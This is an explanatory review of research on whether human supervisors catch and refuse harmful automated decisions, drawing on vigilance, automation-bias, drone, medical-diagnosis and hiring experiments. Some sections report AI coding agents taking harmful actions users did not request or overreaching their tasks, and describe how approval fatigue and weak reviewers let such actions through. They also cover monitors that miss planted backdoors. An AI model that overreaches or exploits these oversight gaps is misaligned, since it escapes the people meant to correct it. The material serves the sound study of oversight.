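# Whether human supervisors of automated systems refuse harmful decisions

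## What a supervisor does, and what counts as a refusal

A human supervisor of an automated system watches the decisions it produces and has the power to stop harmful ones. Public agencies rely on supervisors when software screens benefit claims, hospitals when software reads scans, and armies when software proposes targets. The European Union's AI Act requires human supervision for high-risk systems. These arrangements all depend on supervisors stepping in when they see that a machine is about to injure, disadvantage or endanger someone. Whether supervisors do so is an empirical question, but answering it first requires defining a refusal, because people interfere with automated systems for many reasons besides preventing harm.

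Researchers have only recently tried to agree on what a supervisor of an AI system does. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that grew out of a 2025 seminar at the Dagstuhl computer-science centre in Germany, defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Overseers monitor the system's operation and output, and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. An employee who happens to spot a fault is not yet an overseer, because deliberate oversight requires an organisation to assign the role to someone and train them for it. Under this definition, effectiveness depends on how much rarer and milder harm becomes, so a supervisor who reads every case conscientiously but never stops a harmful one is ineffective.

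### Supervisors, operators, commanders and users

Gaube and colleagues separate a task layer from an oversight layer. In their hospital example, software marks suspected bleeding on head scans. The task layer includes the clinicians who read those marks and make the diagnosis. The oversight layer includes a senior radiologist who audits the diagnoses and a safety officer who watches for a gradual decline in the software's accuracy. The clinicians are operators, meaning they carry out the task or make the decision directly, with or without a machine's help. A supervisor monitors or reviews an automated system's decisions but does not produce them.

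One person can hold both roles. A radiologist who uses the software, overrides a wrong result and reports the pattern to the safety officer is filling both at once. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, a paper on the causal structure of human involvement, Baum and Laux (2026) accept that a person can oversee a process they also run, but they expect this to lead to conflicts of interest and automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine despite evidence that it is wrong.

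A commander sets the machine's goal or limits. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) uses the phrase "human-in-command" for a person with ultimate authority over a system, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) places such a person "over the loop", setting objectives and reviewing aggregate performance. Commanders can rule out a whole class of harmful decisions in advance, but unlike supervisors, they never have to look at a particular case and refuse it.

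A user who takes a machine's advice and then decides is formally an operator too, but if nobody questions the advice, the machine is in effect making the decision and the user is supervising it. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the authority for data protection in the EU's own institutions, gives an example. In 2017, police in Durham, England, began using a tool that sorted suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers still made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they frequently followed the tool. The EDPS argues that when people rely this heavily on recommendations, the organisation should presume that the process is automated and arrange oversight as though the system acted alone.

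### Approval, veto and review after the fact

Supervision takes one of three forms. With approval, the system does not act until the supervisor says yes. With a veto, the system acts unless the supervisor stops it. With review after the fact, the supervisor examines decisions that have already taken effect.

Engineers have long placed approval and veto next to each other on a scale of automation. In the version reproduced by SKYbrary, an aviation-safety library, the computer acts "if the human approves" at level five and allows a limited time for a veto at level six. Baum and Laux object that these adjacent levels differ in kind. They compare approval to a gate, because the process cannot produce a decision without the person, and veto to a switch, because the process runs by default and the person can only redirect it.

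If a supervisor with a veto stops paying attention, every decision goes through, whereas an inattentive supervisor who must approve decisions halts the whole process, harmless decisions included, and somebody soon complains. That pressure pushes approvers to click yes without reading, and their approval then no longer protects anyone. A veto can also fail because the system acts too quickly. An autonomous car brakes in an emergency before any human could stop it, so a person with a formal veto over the braking can't use it in time.

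*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) gives a mild example of review after the fact, in which tutors comment on an AI's answers in chat logs that students have already read. Such a reviewer can sometimes reverse a decision and often prevent the next one like it, but cannot prevent the harm to the first person affected. Baum and Laux point out that a delayed check still comes before decisions take effect if an agency holds the day's decisions until someone has checked the batch. A talk by the lawyer Anne Lauber-Rönsberg, in Langer, Dachselt and colleagues' *Challenges of Human Oversight*, lists examination after someone contests an output as a separate form of human involvement.

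Baum and Laux would not call all three positions oversight. They reserve the term for people who stand outside the process and can correct it, and they count a person whose approval the process requires as part of the process itself. Their view is reasonable for approvers who merely rubber-stamp decisions. But a study of refusal has to include approvers, because they can decline and institutions rely on them to do so.

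### How far advice experiments reach

Much of the evidence on supervisors comes from experiments in which participants do not supervise a system. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that research has mostly concerned the broader area of human-AI decision-making. In a common design, a participant judges a case, sees a machine's recommendation, and gives a final answer. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) shows how researchers score such data. They take the cases where the participant's initial judgement differs from the machine's recommendation, then compute how often participants accept correct advice and how often they accept incorrect advice.

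Experiments in which the answer is the participant's own from the start are informative about whether people can tell bad outputs from good ones, but much less so about whether they would stop a bad one, because disagreeing doesn't interrupt a process or require anyone's permission. Participants who commit to a judgement before seeing the machine's are also better prepared to disagree than a supervisor who sees only the finished output. Some experiments do put people in an oversight role. *Don't blame me* (2026) required participants to resolve dangerous situations while a support system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, and examined how this affected judgements of moral responsibility.

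Field evidence can also come from operators rather than supervisors. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied call workers at a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide whether a report deserves an investigation. A tool showed them a risk score from 1 to 20, and a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Workers followed the tool less often when its score was wrong, even where going against it required a superior's approval. This is encouraging, but as operators, these workers had heard the allegation and could consult the family's records, whereas many supervisors see little beyond what the system shows them.

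### Refusal as four steps

A supervisor refuses a decision when she stops it or declines to approve it because it would do harm. For example, a system might cut off a man's disability payments for missing an appointment when he was in hospital. To refuse the decision and keep his payments going, the supervisor must notice the hospital letter in his file and judge that cutting him off would wrong him. She must also see stopping it as her job, rather than leave it to the appeals office, and place a hold on the decision before the payment date.

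The scheme has a precedent in Bibb Latané and John Darley's social psychology model of how bystanders come to help in an emergency. *Empowering bystanders* summarises the model in five stages: noticing the event, interpreting it as a real problem, assuming personal responsibility, choosing how to help, and carrying it out. Someone who fails to notice the event or misinterprets it never reaches the question of responsibility. The last two stages can reasonably be merged for supervisors, who usually help by pressing a reject button or telephoning someone who has one. Many people can drop out between stages. *How Are Bystanders Involved in Cyberbullying?* cites studies in which 68% of people notice online bullying and 10% directly intervene. However, bystanders have no assigned duty, and one might expect people whose job is to intervene to take responsibility more often.

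Research on oversight has produced similar lists. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) say an effective overseer needs causal power over the system or its effects, knowledge of the situation, self-control, and fitting intentions. Knowledge covers noticing and judging. Causal power and self-control belong to acting, and Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options" such as a stop button that does not work. Fitting intentions come closest to taking the decision as one's own to stop, but they match it only loosely, because a person can sincerely want a harm prevented and still think preventing it is somebody else's job. Gaube and colleagues mention perceived responsibility only as one part of the capacity to intervene. Treating perceived responsibility as a separate step makes it possible to ask whether the supervising role weakens it.

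Since each step depends on the ones before it, the chance of a refusal is a product of conditional probabilities:

P(refusal) = P(notice) × P(judge harmful | notice) × P(take as one's own | notice, judge) × P(act | notice, judge, take as one's own)

If a supervisor succeeds 80% of the time at each of the four steps, she refuses 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.4096, or about 41%, of harmful decisions and lets the rest pass. Making one step perfect raises the total only to 51%. The total also cannot exceed the rate at any single step. If only one in five supervisors who recognise a harm thinks it is her job to stop it, refusals cannot exceed 20%, even with flawless interfaces and training.

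The bars in the formula mean that each rate applies only to supervisors who completed the earlier steps. Multiplying a noticing rate from one experiment by an acting rate from another works only if the people who reach a step resemble the people who started. Suppose half of all supervisors succeed at every step and the other half succeed 60% of the time at each. If each step is measured separately on everyone, the average success rate at each step is 80%, and multiplying across the four steps gives a refusal rate of about 41%. The true rate is about 56%, because careless supervisors are more likely to drop out early, so careful ones make up a growing share of those who remain.

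### Slips, distrust and disobedience

Correcting a slip can look exactly like a refusal. Suppose a prescribing system writes 50 milligrams where it should write 5, and a pharmacist deletes the zero because the form allows only one digit in that field. She has prevented an overdose without refusing anything. If she had deleted it because the dose would injure the patient, the same keystroke would have been a refusal. The difference is her reason, which a log of keystrokes does not record. A decision can also be harmful without involving a slip, as when a hiring filter works as its designers intended and rejects every parent with a gap in their employment.

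General distrust is harder to separate from refusal. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe algorithm aversion as a tendency to ignore a tool's recommendations after seeing that it can err. A supervisor who rejects every decision will stop all the harmful ones without having judged any of them. The difficult case is a loan reviewer who finds that a system has wrongly turned down three applicants from one district, and then sends back every later rejection from that district unread. This is probably a refusal, though a crude one, because her reason concerns harm and applies to a specific group of decisions. If she starts sending back rejections from every district, she is acting on a general distrust of the system.

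Disobedience means defying a person's order, so a supervisor told to stop harmful decisions is obeying when she refuses one. But a machine's output often reflects human orders. For example, a hospital's managers might forbid stays longer than five days, and software might schedule discharges accordingly. A nurse who vetoes the discharge of a patient who cannot yet stand is refusing a harmful decision and also defying her managers. This counts as a refusal, but it is weak evidence about how people treat machines, because what she found difficult may have been defying her managers.

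### Why an override rate does not measure refusal

Organisations can easily count overrides, which are all the times a supervisor replaces or cancels a system's decision, for any reason. Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions, of which 20 are harmful. Supervisor A overrides 30 decisions, 8 of them harmful, and Supervisor B overrides 5, all harmful.

| Measure | Supervisor A | Supervisor B |
|---|---|---|
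| Override rate (overrides ÷ all decisions) | 30 ÷ 1,000 = 3% | 5 ÷ 1,000 = 0.5% |
| Catch rate (harmful decisions stopped ÷ all harmful decisions) | 8 ÷ 20 = 40% | 5 ÷ 20 = 25% |
| Share of justified overrides (harmful decisions stopped ÷ all overrides) | 8 ÷ 30 = about 27% | 5 ÷ 5 = 100% |
| Harmful decisions let through | 12 | 15 |

Supervisor A overrides six times as often as supervisor B but stops only three more harmful decisions. B overrides only harmful decisions but misses three quarters of them. A third supervisor who picks 30 decisions at random would have the same 3% override rate as A, but on average she would catch only 3% of the harmful decisions, while A catches 40%. A very low override rate limits how many harmful decisions a supervisor can have caught, since five overrides can catch at most five. But a supervisor who overrides 30 decisions could have caught all 20 harmful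 ones or none, so a higher rate is almost no guide to how many she caught.

The table counts an override as "justified" only if the decision was harmful, so some of A's other 22 overrides may have been sensible corrections of slips. The catch rate is also a flawed measure of refusal because it includes lucky hits, such as the blindfolded supervisor's few catches, which are not refusals.

Signal detection theory separates how well a person tells two kinds of case apart (sensitivity) from how much evidence they require before acting (the criterion). *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) argues that ordinary measures of accuracy and reliance can hide a shift in the criterion. Sensitivity is z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate), where z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. It is about 1.8 for A and 2.6 for B, after a standard correction for B's zero false alarms. B tells the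 cases apart better than A and also requires stronger evidence before acting. However, these measures can't distinguish a supervisor who is sure that a decision is harmful but keeps quiet out of fear from one who was never sure.

Hospital data show that an override rate can reveal little about whether the overrides were appropriate. The direction is reversed in these data, because doctors override a machine's warnings to go ahead with a prescription rather than refusing a machine's decision. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies and found average override rates from 46.2% to 96.2%, with reviewers judging from 29.4% to 100% of the overrides appropriate. Two of those studies had similar override rates but very different shares of appropriate overrides. In one, doctors overrode 78.2% of warnings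 about doses for patients with kidney trouble, and 29.4% of the overrides were appropriate. In the other, outpatient doctors overrode 81% of drug-allergy warnings, and 94% of the overrides were appropriate.

*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore recommends combining correction rates with reviews of individual cases. If the reviewers look only at overrides, the catch rate is still unknown, because calculating it requires counting the harmful decisions that nobody stopped. For companies whose AI agents do internal work, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes planting known flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, and measuring the share that both the automated monitors and the human reviewers miss. Subtracting that share from one gives a catch rate for the monitors and reviewers combined, but only for the kinds of harm that the testers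 planted.

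## Whether supervisors notice a harmful decision

Harmful decisions are hard to notice when nearly everything a supervisor reviews is fine. Psychologists and engineers studied this problem long before anyone supervised AI, because radar operators, baggage screeners and pilots all face it. They found several ways a competent, willing person can miss something in plain view. In experiments from 2026, programmers checking software agents and physicians checking a diagnostic system still missed a great deal, though the amount depended heavily on the set-up.

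### Long watches and rare targets

The British psychologist Norman Mackworth ran the founding experiments on sustained attention in the 1940s, to find out why radar operators overlooked submarines. His volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial in equal steps and reported the occasional double step. Anyone looking for a double step could see it, but the volunteers missed more of them as the session wore on. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. A supervisor's catch rate therefore depends on how long she has been watching, so a short trial of an oversight arrangement will tend to make it look more effective than it is.

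People are more likely to miss something when it is rare, even in a short session. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005) had volunteers search for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed a much larger share of the tools when few pictures contained one than when half did.

Some of this is a sensible adjustment rather than a lapse, and signal detection theory explains why. Suppose every decision leaves the supervisor with an impression of how suspicious it looks. For harmless decisions these impressions follow a normal curve, and for harmful ones they follow the same curve shifted upwards by d′, her sensitivity. To keep the total cost of her mistakes as low as possible, she should stop a decision only if her impression is at least β times as likely to come from a harmful decision as from a harmless one, where

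β = (number of harmless decisions ÷ number of harmful ones) × (cost of a needless stop ÷ cost of a missed harm)

Her catch rate is then

catch rate = Φ(d′/2 − (ln β)/d′)

where ln is the natural logarithm and Φ turns a position on the normal curve into a proportion. The table takes a supervisor with a sensitivity of 2 who minds both kinds of mistake equally.

| Harmful decisions per 1,000 | β | Catch rate | Harmful decisions caught | Harmful decisions let through |
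|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 84% | 421 | 79 |
| 100 | 9 | 46% | 46 | 54 |
| 10 | 99 | 10% | 1 | 9 |

The supervisor is equally perceptive in every row. As the system improves, she demands more evidence before stopping a decision, because most of her suspicions would be false alarms. The number of harmful decisions falls fiftyfold from the top row to the bottom, while the number that get past her falls only about ninefold. The better system is still safer, but its supervisor catches only one of the ten remaining harmful decisions that she is employed to stop.

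The catch rate depends heavily on how bad each kind of error is for the supervisor. If a missed harm is 99 times as bad for her as a needless stop, β returns to 1 in the bottom row and the catch rate returns to 84%. A reviewer who gets a complaint about every needless delay, but never hears from the people injured by a wrong decision, has a strong reason to set her criterion high. Real supervisors don't calculate β and often don't know how rare harmful decisions are, but the model predicts the direction of Wolfe's result.

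### Relying on the machine

Mackworth's and Wolfe's volunteers had only their own eyes to rely on. A supervisor usually also sees a machine's output, which changes what she looks for. In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, with their colleagues, had students fly a simulated aircraft while monitoring its gauges. Some students also had an automated aid that announced most of the events they were supposed to respond to. When the aid failed to announce an event, these students missed it more often than students who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended a wrong action, many students took it even though the gauges contradicted it. Both the missed events (errors of omission) and the wrong actions (errors of commission) are examples of automation bias.

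Supervisors can make both errors. A benefits reviewer who opens only the files that software has flagged makes an error of omission whenever she misses a wrongly refused claim that it didn't flag. If she opens a file but follows the software's recommendation rather than the hospital letter inside, she makes an error of commission.

People who rely on a machine also gradually lose their understanding of the work. In her 1983 essay *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating routine work leaves people to step in when the automation fails, but takes away the practice that would prepare them to do so. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) studied a related problem, which researchers call being out of the loop, in people who made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system. After the system failed, those who had left the decisions entirely to it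 understood their situation less well and took longer to decide than those who had been deciding for themselves.

So a more reliable system can make its rare harmful decisions even harder to catch than the table shows. The table holds the supervisor's sensitivity fixed, but her sensitivity falls if she stops checking the evidence or forgets how to read it. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes such an effect in his experiments. People came to rely more on assistants that gave direct answers than on assistants that supported deliberation, and when the answers later turned out wrong, that reliance made them worse at detecting even obvious errors.

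*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of visible failures on 36 people who knew at least basic Python and worked with an AI coding agent. Each person completed six programming tasks. In two of them the agent's code was correct, in two it had a defect that made the automatic checks fail, and in two it had a silent defect that the checks missed. The researchers had warned everyone that passing the checks did not guarantee correct code.

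Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. They usually did not suspect that they had missed the others, and rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 on 34 of the 43 unresolved tasks. They caught 12 of the 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. Visible failures seem to make people look harder, but perhaps only until the next correct task. The 11 tasks came from just six people, though, and across the whole experiment participants did no better on silent defects after a visible failure than before one.

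Rarity cannot explain these misses, because a third of the tasks contained a silent defect and another third failed openly. Self-described beginners resolved 17% of the silent defects, while advanced programmers resolved 57%. Familiarity with AI agents made no detectable difference. After the researchers showed participants their results from the first three tasks, the share of silent defects they resolved rose from 28% to 51%, but their confidence hardly changed. The participants were closer to operators than to supervisors, since they had requested the code and could rewrite it, and the defects would not necessarily have hurt anyone. But like supervisors, they had to find problems in output that looked plausible.

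### Approval and veto in drone experiments

An inattentive supervisor would presumably catch fewer harmful decisions when the system acts unless vetoed than when it must wait for approval. Experimenters have compared the two arrangements using simulated drones. Engineers in this field call the veto arrangement "management by exception" and the approval arrangement "management by consent".

Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) tested how many simulated aircraft one person could control while searching for targets. They varied how much the software did on its own and how good its advice was. People performed clearly better when the software needed their approval to act than when it acted unless they vetoed it. They also did better with approval than with full manual control. Manual control may have overloaded them, while having only a veto may have given them too little reason to look. The experiment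 measured how well people carried out a mission, not how many wrongful decisions they stopped.

*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) describes an experiment in which each participant supervised four simulated armed drones in two half-hour missions, at one of four levels of automation. At the highest level, participants had a veto. They did best on several measures, and their drones spent less time waiting for attention, but the drones also destroyed more friendly targets by mistake. The mission score deducted points for these strikes, yet when plans changed often, the veto group still scored significantly higher than the group one level down. An organisation that judged the arrangements by overall score could therefore choose the one with the most wrongful strikes. With only three participants at each level,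 one inattentive person might have produced the difference in strikes, so the result is better taken as a warning about scoring than as a measurement of how much a veto increases wrongful strikes.

Mitchell and colleagues classify a wrongful strike as an error of commission, meaning a wrong action rather than a failure to act. But when a person has only a veto, the drone strikes unless they stop it, so they can allow a wrongful strike by doing nothing. A supervisor with a veto must also decide when to step in. For example, if an air traffic controller overrides software that keeps aircraft apart early, she adds to her own work and disrupts traffic over a conflict that the software might have resolved. If she waits until the conflict is obvious, she has little time to take over a deteriorating situation. Requiring her approval avoids this problem because the software can't act until she answers.

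### Approval fatigue

Programmers who use AI agents are strongly tempted to click yes without reading, because an agent may ask permission for each command it runs on their computers. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, describes approval fatigue in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* as the point at which people stop paying close attention to what they are approving. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), both Anthropic and Perplexity, another AI company, told a US government consultation that approval fatigue was a core vulnerability.

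Supervisors can miss harmful decisions for reasons other than tiredness. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that an approver has to follow the agent's plan over many steps, remember what it has already done and anticipate side effects, and that current interfaces are not designed to help with this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about AI agents and users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, some of which overlap with the 80, the prompt gave too little information about what the command would do to the files, so a user could have read it in full and still missed the harm.

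*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that people may repeatedly approve an agent's actions out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a long run of approvals doesn't show that they trust it. Anyone who relaxes checks on the basis of past approvals may therefore misjudge what the user wants.

### The Claude Code trial

The largest measurement of approval fatigue comes from Anthropic, which has a stake in the result. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. Most commands are harmless, so this figure alone is weak evidence about whether users notice harmful ones. Their response to the plans that Claude presents for approval is more informative, since they reject 39% of them. People reject plans for many reasons unrelated to harm, but they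 evidently read them. However, 62% of users have either bypassed permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions begin with the checks bypassed.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study on whether people would catch a dangerous command. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never actually ran.

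The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, a feature in which a classifier checks each action in place of the user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 commands and both allowed 110.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
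|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or auto mode could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than auto mode alone. The testers blocked 15% of the commands that auto mode also blocked, but only 5% of those it missed, where they might have been most useful. People and software apparently found some of the same commands hard to recognise as harmful, so it would be a mistake to treat the human as an independent second check.

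Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This drop may be a vigilance decrement, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the results don't show any individual's performance declining. Testers who had already passed 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. The published results also omit how often the testers and auto mode blocked harmless commands. Without those rates, it is impossible to tell whether testers had stopped noticing danger or had come to require more evidence of it. The missing rates also limit the comparison with auto mode, which might have blocked many harmless commands too.

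Anthropic has a clear interest in the result. It published the trial in the announcement that made auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers, and in October 2026 it said it would extend that default to most of its Claude apps. The company says that team and enterprise customers who use auto mode submit about 25% more code changes, and that the feature makes its models for long tasks more practical. Before the results came out, Anthropic employee Cat Wu said the main risks under auto mode were "far lower than the average human reviewer", according to the programmer Simon Willison.

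A conflict of interest could have influenced the choice of task or of what to publish, but it seems unlikely to have produced a gap of 75 percentage points by itself. The 13.6% is less reliable as an estimate of what programmers do at work. Testers had no code of their own to lose, which might have made them careless, but they also knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. Anthropic has some evidence from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had mostly chosen their own mode, and an AI model graded the harm. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. This advice seems inconsistent with the trial's results unless people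 pay much more attention when they know the stakes are high, which the trial did not test.

People can do far better in other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of this overreach. Most of the actions they let through were far from catastrophic. For instance, 30 of 34 participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight. Excluding that action, participants blocked about 68%.

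Rarity may explain part of the difference, since overreach made up 39% of Yan's actions while each Claude Code tester met one dangerous command among many harmless ones. Yan's prompts also described each action in everyday language, and her whole study took about eleven minutes, both of which may have contributed. In another of her conditions, a model screened the actions and passed only ten to the participant, including all seven overreaches. Although overreach made up 70% of what these participants saw, and they had fewer prompts to tire them, they blocked 53.9% of it, slightly less than the people who saw everything. This suggests that rarity isn't the whole explanation. Participants in all of her conditions reported a high sense of control.

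### Physicians and a failing heart-sound classifier

Permission prompts are a poor test of expertise, because many people who answer them are in the middle of other work and some can't interpret the command. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested trained people on a task from their own field. Forty-eight participants each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. The researchers call them all physicians, though 18 were final-year medical students. The participants were operators, since they made the diagnoses themselves, but the experiment tested whether they would notice when the software went wrong. Hospitals expect clinicians to provide that safeguard.

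The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had edited its answers by hand so that it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last. In the last block, they also paired each recording with the picture of a different heart sound, as a sign that something was badly wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so participants were correct exactly when they disagreed with it. They therefore overrode 58% of its wrong outputs and accepted the other 42%. Anyone who had realized the AI was always wrong could have scored 100% by choosing the opposite answer each time.

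Half of the participants saw the AI's answer before they listened. The other half had to listen and classify first, and could revise their classification after seeing the AI's answer. Designers call this second procedure cognitive forcing. The researchers expected it to protect people from the AI's mistakes, but it brought no overall improvement. In the last block, the participants who classified first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

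In the judge-first group, participants' unassisted first answers did not become less accurate over the session, but their final answers were less accurate than their first ones once the AI had become unreliable. In the last block, a final answer could be worse than the first only if the participant had replaced a correct judgement with the AI's wrong one. Participants also lost confidence in their first answers, and this happened before they lost trust in the system. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants responded to disagreement by doubting themselves rather than the AI. If so, some of them had already noticed the discrepancy but misjudged which answer was wrong.

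After the session, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed it. A person can reject several wrong outputs one at a time without concluding that the system is broken. In a hospital, that person might never report the fault, and colleagues who trust the same software would keep getting wrong answers.

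The experiment was more extreme than clinical practice in some ways, since real classifiers seldom collapse within 40 cases and physicians normally have a patient and a medical history in front of them. The blocks always came in the same order, and the mismatched pictures appeared only in the last one, so their contribution to the poor results there is unknown. Experience made no difference, which suggests that the students' inexperience doesn't explain the results, but only 11 participants were experienced doctors. Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) had already argued in *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* that clinicians' watchfulness is an unreliable safeguard, and the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) also warns against assuming that people will review AI output consistently. The heart-sound results support them, although participants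 did stop more than half of the wrong answers from a system that was wrong every time.

### Seeing the danger and not acting

Mackworth's volunteers missed signals because their attention had lapsed, but supervisors can also fail to step in while keeping their eyes on the task. In a 2018 test-track study by Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo Cars, participants sat behind the wheel of a car that steered and controlled its own speed. They were supposed to take over if necessary, so they were supervisors who could override the car. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* reports that almost 30% let the car drive straight into an object on the road.

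These drivers were watching the obstacle, not their phones. *Automation Expectation Mismatch: Incorrect Prediction Despite Eyes on Threat and Hands on Wheel*, by Victor and colleagues, explains that they expected the car to deal with it and didn't notice in time that it wasn't going to respond. On an ordinary journey, the right reaction to most obstacles is to let the car brake, and for the first few seconds a car that is about to brake looks the same as one that isn't.

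People working at a desk can also look at a problem without noticing it. Dissanayake and colleagues tracked programmers' eyes and found no gaze measure that reliably distinguished the tasks in which they caught a silent defect from those in which they missed it. Time spent on the task distinguished them much better. An alarm that sounds when a supervisor looks away would therefore have helped few of the people who approved defective code, and it would not have sounded for the Volvo drivers, who were looking at the obstacle.

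## Whether supervisors overrule discriminatory recommendations

A supervisor can understand a harmful decision and still see nothing wrong with it, especially when the harm is discrimination. If software wrongly stops a man's disability payments, the supervisor can see the mistake from the hospital letter in his file. But when software ranks a woman just below an equally good man, her file may look fine, because the harm is visible only in how the software ranks women across hundreds of files. If the supervisor also prefers men, the ranking will look sensible to her.

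If she approves the ranking, there are three possible explanations. She may not have seen the bias. She may have shared it, in which case she would have put the man first without any software. Or she may have seen it and disapproved, but accepted the ranking anyway, perhaps because she thought her employer wanted her to. A chart of the software's rankings by gender might help a supervisor who missed the bias, but would do little to change the mind of one who shared it. To tell the explanations apart, researchers need to know what participants knew about the bias, how they would have chosen without the software, and why they chose as they did.

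### Early experiments with risk scores

In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), the computer scientists Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked people recruited online to read descriptions of real defendants and estimate how likely each one was to miss a court date or be rearrested if released before trial. Some participants also saw an algorithm's estimate. Seeing it made their own estimates more accurate, though still less accurate than the algorithm's alone, and they were poor judges of both their own accuracy and the algorithm's. The algorithm's estimates also raised participants' estimates more for Black defendants than for white ones.

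Green and Chen had a separate group make estimates without the algorithm, so they could distinguish the prejudice people already had from what the advice added. But they could not tell whether participants realised they were using the advice differently for Black and white defendants.

### The Joint Research Centre experiment

Researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, later ran an experiment in which participants did know about the bias. For *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany, half from human resources and half from banking, to choose whom to hire or lend to.

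The applicants were 528 real members of the public in the two countries, who did two tasks in February 2023. In one, they had five minutes to add up as many rows of four numbers as they could. In the other, they received a 100-point loan that grew to 300 points and decided how much to repay, from nothing to the full 300. The professionals later saw 12 pairs of these applicants and picked one from each pair. They knew each applicant's gender, nationality, age, education, income and score on a short interview questionnaire. Those in human resources earned more if the person they hired had completed more sums, and the bankers earned whatever their borrower repaid. Applicants received money only if a professional chose them, so discrimination cost them money, although a hired applicant's wage was only €4.30.

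About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third received recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest received them from a "generic" AI that used both. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade. For example, it might show two plus signs next to a man's gender and two minus signs next to the gender of the woman competing with him.

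The professionals overrode many recommendations, but they did not override the discriminatory AI more often than the fair one. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper by the same team, reports that even when the AI graded one applicant two steps above the other, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Even a vigilant group might have shown only a modest difference between the two AIs, since many of the discriminatory AI's recommendations depended on income or education and would have been the same without the bias. Finding no difference at all suggests that the warning had little effect on whether people followed the advice.

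The two AIs had different effects on who got chosen. Professionals deciding alone favoured women over men and Germans over Italians. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, but the preference for Germans remained. Professionals with the generic AI favoured men over women and still favoured Germans over Italians. The advice had little influence on any one choice, but the 477 professionals with the generic AI made 5,724 choices between them, and a small influence can change which group is favoured overall across that many choices.

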